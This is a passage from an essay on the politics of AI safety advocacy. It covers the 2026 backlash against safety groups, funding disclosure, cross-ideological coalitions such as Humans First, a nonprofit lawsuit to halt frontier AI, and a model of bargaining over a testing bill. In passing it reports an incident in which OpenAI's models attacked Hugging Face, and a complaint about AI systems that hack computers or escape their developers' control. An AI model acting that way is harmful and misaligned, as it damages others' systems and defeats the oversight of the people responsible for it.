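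So far the main consequence has been to give opponents material for attacks. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit works on AI and civil rights, says the money on both sides has led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist. Her nonprofit took no part in either side's campaigns, but she finds it harder to get attention for the harms it works on.

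#### The backlash of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. His posts drew 173 million views. Many critics then attacked people and groups that warn about AI, often accusing them of being part of a paid influence campaign.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was promoting these attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling AI safety a cult or linking it to the "woke left." All nine surged after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, to the investment firm that Andreessen and Horowitz founded, or to the White House. Others belonged to Innovation Council Action,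 a nonprofit that promotes President Trump's AI agenda. The group claimed to have $100 million but started slowly, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*

Johnston's data fit a coordinated campaign, but they also fit people with similar interests reacting to the same news. He searched for accounts making these attacks, so he was bound to find them, and sincere critics would also have posted more in a week when many people were discussing AI. He reports that some heavy posters had no known ties to the industry, and he accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scrutiny. His group was among those OpenAI had subpoenaed, so he isn't a neutral observer. The evidence shows fairly well who was amplifying the attacks, but not that anyone directed them.

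The attacks mostly used public facts. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) warns of supposedly neutral experts who want to oversee AI companies. It criticises METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, by citing its leader's past support for open borders and METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. These facts may matter to some readers, but METR wasn't hiding them, and they don't show that its tests are wrong.

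Trump joined the backlash, calling fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX" and writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about. The public seems to have been less suspicious. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 percent of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. That poll asked about company executives, though, and people may judge campaigners differently.

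### The claim that China pays for the protests

Similar claims preceded Trump's remark about China. In May 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the Stratos Project, a data center planned for 40,000 acres. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes other wealthy technology investors making similar claims about data center opponents with little direct evidence.

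The theory has some evidence behind it. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media and covert accounts spreading criticism of American data centers. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reviewed Alethea's examples and found that nearly all of them repeated work by American journalists and researchers, often for audiences outside the United States. One was thermal footage that the American broadcaster PBS had already aired. Alethea did not dispute this, and told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact." When a Chinese account reposts a story about electricity bills, that doesn't show that anyone in Utah was paid to oppose data centers or that the story is wrong.

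The Utah protesters and Encode's staff had given their reasons openly, and both groups were still accused of hidden motives. Candour can't prevent such accusations, because someone who wants to discredit a group can make them without finding a secret. Andrew Ng's suspicion of anyone who raises a popular worry about AI also applies to people who have always held it.

A clean record may still help once the charge has been made. Suppose a county board thinks 80 percent of groups are candid, and opponents accuse candid and secretive groups equally often. The accusation then tells the board nothing, and its belief should stay at 0.8. Now suppose the accused group can publish all its donors and its emails about the project, and that 90 percent of candid groups would do so, but only 30 percent of secretive ones. If the group publishes, the board's belief rises to

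(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92.

If the group refuses, the belief falls to 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36. These numbers are invented, but they show why an accusation can leave a candid group better off, if the group opens its files and the board considers what is in them.

The Utah organisers' lawsuit works in a similar way. A court can order both sides to hand over documents, so a group with secret funding takes a risk if it sues over being accused of it. Leading the Future was in a worse position when Johnston found the invented reporter. It said a vendor had acted alone, which may well be true, but outsiders had just learned of one hidden operation and had reason to wonder about others.

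Opening the files has drawbacks. Some candid groups would refuse because they have promised their donors privacy or fear harassment by opponents, and the board would wrongly count their refusal as a sign of guilt. A correction also reaches fewer people than an accusation made on national television. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who heard Kevin O'Leary's claim also heard him retract it.

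## AI risk coalitions whose members have different reasons

People can back the same law for different reasons without hiding any of them. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges who disagree about fundamental principles often still agree on the result of a case and on a narrow explanation for it. One judge may want to stop a factory dumping waste in a river to protect the neighbours' property rights, and another to protect their health. Both can rule that the dumping was illegal without settling their disagreement about principles.

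An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech," from agreement on particular practices. Campaigns need agreement on practices to pass a law, since two groups that both want "responsible AI" may want opposite rules.

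### Present harms and future ones

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea to the split between people who work on AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas feared that public quarrels would lead policymakers to treat both sides as interest groups instead of experts.

They recommend setting a disagreement aside when it looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is limits on military AI, where a campaigner who fears for civilians under today's drones can support the same treaty as one who fears losing control of future drones. Another is rules against AI-generated disinformation, because a society that can't tell what is true will handle both present and future dangers badly.

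Stix and Maas also list drawbacks. Partners who never examine their differences may not know where their agreement ends, so the agreement can collapse when a new question comes up. Setting the argument aside may also keep them from finding a policy both would have preferred. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is an agreement on principles so vague that nobody can act on them, because the partners get no policy and have stopped discussing their differences.

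An American judge who reaches the same result as colleagues for different reasons can write a separate opinion that the other judges can read, so their disagreement is unresolved but not hidden. If a campaign keeps its reasons to itself and a partner would withdraw on learning them, the two don't have the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, because the partner never consented to an ally with those reasons. The residents in the county example might not care that an outside group fears AI. But if the group suspects they would care enough to leave, it can't use Sunstein to justify keeping quiet.

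### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) says the ban should stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

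Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute drew attention to this mix by asking who would have predicted that Bannon would sign the same letter as Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures.

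The signatories' reasons were public from the start. A paragraph published with the statement lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security risks, and human extinction. Anyone who signed because of jobs could see that others were signing because they feared extinction. Many signatories also published their own reasons. Prince Harry, for example, wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it."

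But they did not all agree on what they had signed. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes one supporter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement uses the word "prohibition." If a company could prove its superintelligence was safe, Russell might be satisfied, but someone who had signed to keep people from becoming obsolete would have as much reason to object as before. Stix and Maas had this kind of unexamined boundary in mind. Signing also takes little effort, so the statement is weak evidence that the coalition would stay united behind a bill.

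A second declaration, in early 2026, brought together a similar range of people. Ben Cumming of the institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing." The declaration's priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies." Nearly anyone can endorse headings this broad, but its supporters will disagree when someone has to specify which companies are accountable to whom.

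### Humans First

The group Humans First also began as an alliance of people with different reasons, but the public had to learn about its origins mostly from reporters. Joe Allen, a writer who had worked on Bannon's show *War Room*, discussed the idea in 2025 with two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the center's staff incorporated the group in January 2026 and the center lent it money. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given the center millions of dollars.)

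Humans First launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, led the right-wing coalition. In April the group rebranded as purely conservative and she became its chair.

Its founders had different reasons for starting it. Allen mostly objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. He was never convinced that AI would ruin humanity, but he thought the warnings could support a social movement even if they were exaggerated. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people kill themselves. Allen and the center had talked for months and evidently understood that they disagreed. It is less clear how much Kremer knew. In the summer she said she had first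 heard of effective altruism, the movement that much of the center's funding comes from, only a couple of months earlier.

The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that some of Trump's allies suspected an astroturf operation. Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Coefficient Giving, and that she didn't know who he was. That may be true, but the group still owes money to a nonprofit his foundation had supported. Kremer told Transformer that the debt exists but declined to say how large it is, and the group didn't answer when asked whether it had other funders.

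The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* criticizes the group for not mentioning on its website the effective altruists who founded it. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also advises Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that promotes Trump's AI agenda, so he had a reason to make the group look bad. But he would have had much less to reveal if the website had named the founders and stated the amount of the loan.

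According to Transformer, the suspicion seems to have played a significant part in the April rebrand, which ended the cross-party experiment. Kremer gives a practical explanation, saying that conservatives and liberals talk to their supporters differently and that members have to trust their leaders. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left over the split. The new branding did not satisfy the critics. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused the group of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to organise protests against data centers.

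No one has shown that the center directs Humans First now, and Kremer has filled the group with people from Trump's campaigns. Humans First looks more like a spin-off than a front group, though it has not disclosed its debt to the center.

Residents opposing a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, joined a national day of protest organised by Humans First. Some progressives had already emailed Renee Spaziani, one of the local organisers, with worries about Humans First's politics. She learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. She carried on, saying her focus was on opposing the data center.

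None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First. Their alliance continued after Kremer's past came out. The article does not mention anyone telling them about the Center for AI Safety or asking whether they would mind.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

Brendan Steinhauser, who had recommended Kremer for the job, leads another group, the Alliance for Secure AI. On November 12, 2026, the Alliance joined Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

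The plaintiffs had to fit this aim into a law written for other purposes, as the snail darter's defenders did. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself, trying to build superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

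The law also lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, and California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time can count as such a loss. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits argue the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. They have to establish this to sue, but it is clearly not their reason for suing.

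The four groups that sued to stop the development of advanced AI stated their real aim on the third page of their complaint. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) warns of "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet" and declares that "Defendants must be stopped." The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) is just as direct. The groups' private discussions are unknown, but each group put its name to a document that contains the most controversial reason. A donor to Heat Initiative who thinks talk of extinction is foolish can find out that the group endorsed it and stop giving.

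California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the same law, over the July incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face, but describes the danger quite differently from the nonprofits. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The state and the nonprofits could both win rulings that OpenAI broke the law without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone.

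Because the nonprofits say openly that they want a halt, the companies can't embarrass them by revealing it. The nonprofits could still lose, since a judge may well decide that a consumer law is the wrong tool for stopping an entire technology. No court had ruled by mid-November.

### The argument over candour within AI safety

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of hiding a belief that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. They claimed that many people held this view privately but much more loudly endorsed responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger precautions as their models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when every public statement was true.

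Their argument is partly about allies. They report that people they tried to persuade told them theirs was a minority view, because most safety experts seemed to accept continued development. They also object that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the scaling policies to portray a moratorium as extreme. If the experts backing the compromise secretly agreed with the supposed extremists, their silence made that group look more isolated than it was. In terms of the credibility models, the experts who kept quiet preserved their own influence while their more candid allies lost credibility.

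One reader answered that campaigners can honestly support a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it could pass, and that is dishonest only if they misrepresent their preference elsewhere. The reader also thought "misleading" was a fairer word than "lying," and the traditional definition of a lie supports that distinction. Alfour was unpersuaded. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, he describes a critic who argued that courts don't consider omissions to be lies, since witnesses separately swear to tell "the whole truth." The critic has a point about the word "lie," but courts ask for the whole truth because omissions can mislead a jury.

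The minimum-wage reply defends the policies, but not an advocate who lets a legislator believe that $15 is all that anyone serious wants.

Leahy and Gabe had also complained of "the loudest silence" from Paul Christiano, one of the main promoters of scaling policies. The same day, Christiano published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, in which he openly took a position close to the $15 one. He argued that good policies could greatly reduce the risk but were no substitute for regulation, and that a world united around preventing catastrophe could do even better with a lasting, well-enforced global pause.

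Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote *We're Not Ready* after several people asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause in AI development. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him, but that he was less sure about a partial pause. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her, so readers could take this into account when judging his support for a policy that Anthropic had just adopted.

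Admitting a preference for a halt did not visibly hurt the more modest proposal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted comparable policies within about seven months. But the companies may have had their own reasons, and few politicians read the forums where these posts appeared, so this is a weak test of whether candour does harm.

Some people who supported company policies without calling for a halt did not secretly want one. Nora Belrose wrote in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that she would oppose a global pause even if one were achievable, partly because she worried about the global government needed to enforce it. Leahy and Gabe based their charge on private conversations that outsiders can't check, so we don't know how many of the people who stayed quiet agreed with them and how many agreed with Belrose. A norm of stating one's views on grave matters would help us find out, which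 is a good argument for the norm even if "lying" is the wrong word for staying quiet.

### Doubts about a mass movement

Anton Leicht's 2025 case against building a popular AI safety movement raises a problem that candour may not solve. He argues that such a movement would have to recruit people with other concerns. If so, it would be odd to expect those recruits to fight for the founders' priorities. The recruits might prefer a ban on chatbots in schools to rules for testing the most capable models, and in a democratic movement they would outvote the founders.

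What happened to Humans First partly supports his worry. It began as a cross-party project of the Center for AI Safety, but within months of its launch it had become a conservative organisation planning a bus tour against data centers. Yet in May it published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters asked him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. That is close to what many AI risk groups want. So a movement with other concerns can still produce a useful demand, though its founders can't rely on it to do so.

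Groups that work on present harms have a different objection. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter ignored what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They knew why the institute wanted a pause and disliked the reason, so more disclosure would not have persuaded them. Merve Hickok's difficulty in getting attention for civil rights suggests that catastrophic risk does compete with present harms for attention, although experiments found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms.

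The division is not fixed. Attack of the Fanboy lists Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, among the supporters of the 2026 declaration. She had long criticised warnings about rogue AI as a distraction from the power of technology companies. She could support making those companies accountable without changing that view.

### When someone offers a weaker bill

Suppose a child safety group and an AI risk group both support a bill that would require companies to have AI models independently tested before release. The testers would check whether a model encourages children to harm themselves, and whether it could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator could block a model that failed.

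Alliances like this already exist. LASST, a legal nonprofit, organised a court filing to defend a law on disclosing AI training data, and the signatories included child safety groups such as Fairplay and AI groups such as Encode. That coalition only had to defend a law that had already passed, whereas the two groups supporting the testing bill will probably have to bargain over its contents.

Before the two groups announce anything, the AI risk group should tell its partner that it mainly fears a catastrophe, who funds it, and whether it would like AI development to stop altogether. The child safety group should say whether age limits alone would satisfy it and whether it takes money from AI companies. The groups that joined a child safety coalition without noticing OpenAI's role would have wanted to know about such funding. Each group should also say which parts of the bill it can't give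 up. They can publish both reasons side by side, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* did.

Now a legislator offers to pass a narrower bill at once. It keeps the tests for self-harm but drops the ones for weapons and loss of control. The invented numbers below show how much each group values each outcome.

| Outcome | Child safety group | AI risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Full bill | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow bill | 8 | 1 |
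| No bill | 0 | 0 |

If they refuse, they will get either the full bill, with probability p, or nothing, so refusing is worth 10p to each of them. The child safety group should therefore refuse only if p is above 0.8, while the AI risk group should refuse if p is above 0.1. If p is between 0.1 and 0.8, the two groups will want different things even if both are honest and have the same information.

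Suppose p is really 0.4. Refusing means the child safety group gives up a certain 8 for an expected 4, while the AI risk group gives up only 1 for the same 4. The AI risk group therefore has a reason to exaggerate the full bill's chances. If it persuades its partner that p is 0.85, the partner will refuse and, on average, be worse off. The partner can discount this advice or ask another lobbyist if it knows why the AI risk group cares about the bill. If it thinks both groups mainly want to protect children, it has no reason to do either, and may feel used if the bill fails.

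Disclosure also makes a better bargain possible. If the child safety group knows what the AI risk group needs, it can ask the legislator to add independent checks on each company's most capable models. Suppose this raises the narrow bill's value to the AI risk group from 1 to 5 without lowering its value to the child safety group. The AI risk group should now refuse the bill only if p is above 0.5, so both groups accept it when p is 0.4.

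Who benefits from such a clause depends on its details. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* describes an Illinois bill requiring independent audits of whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments, whereas California and New York rely on the companies' reports. Such an audit would help the AI risk group if a company had promised to test its models for weapons risks, but it would do little for children if the company had made no commitments to protect them.

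Sometimes no clause will resolve the disagreement. The AI risk group may think the narrow bill is worse than nothing, because politicians could then claim to have dealt with AI. It would refuse the bill at any value of p, and it should tell its partner so before the campaign starts. The two groups could agree that either may accept an offer alone, and that the other will explain its opposition without accusing its former partner of selling out. If a different legislator offered to keep the weapons tests and drop the ones for self-harm, the child safety group would be the one asking its partner to hold out.
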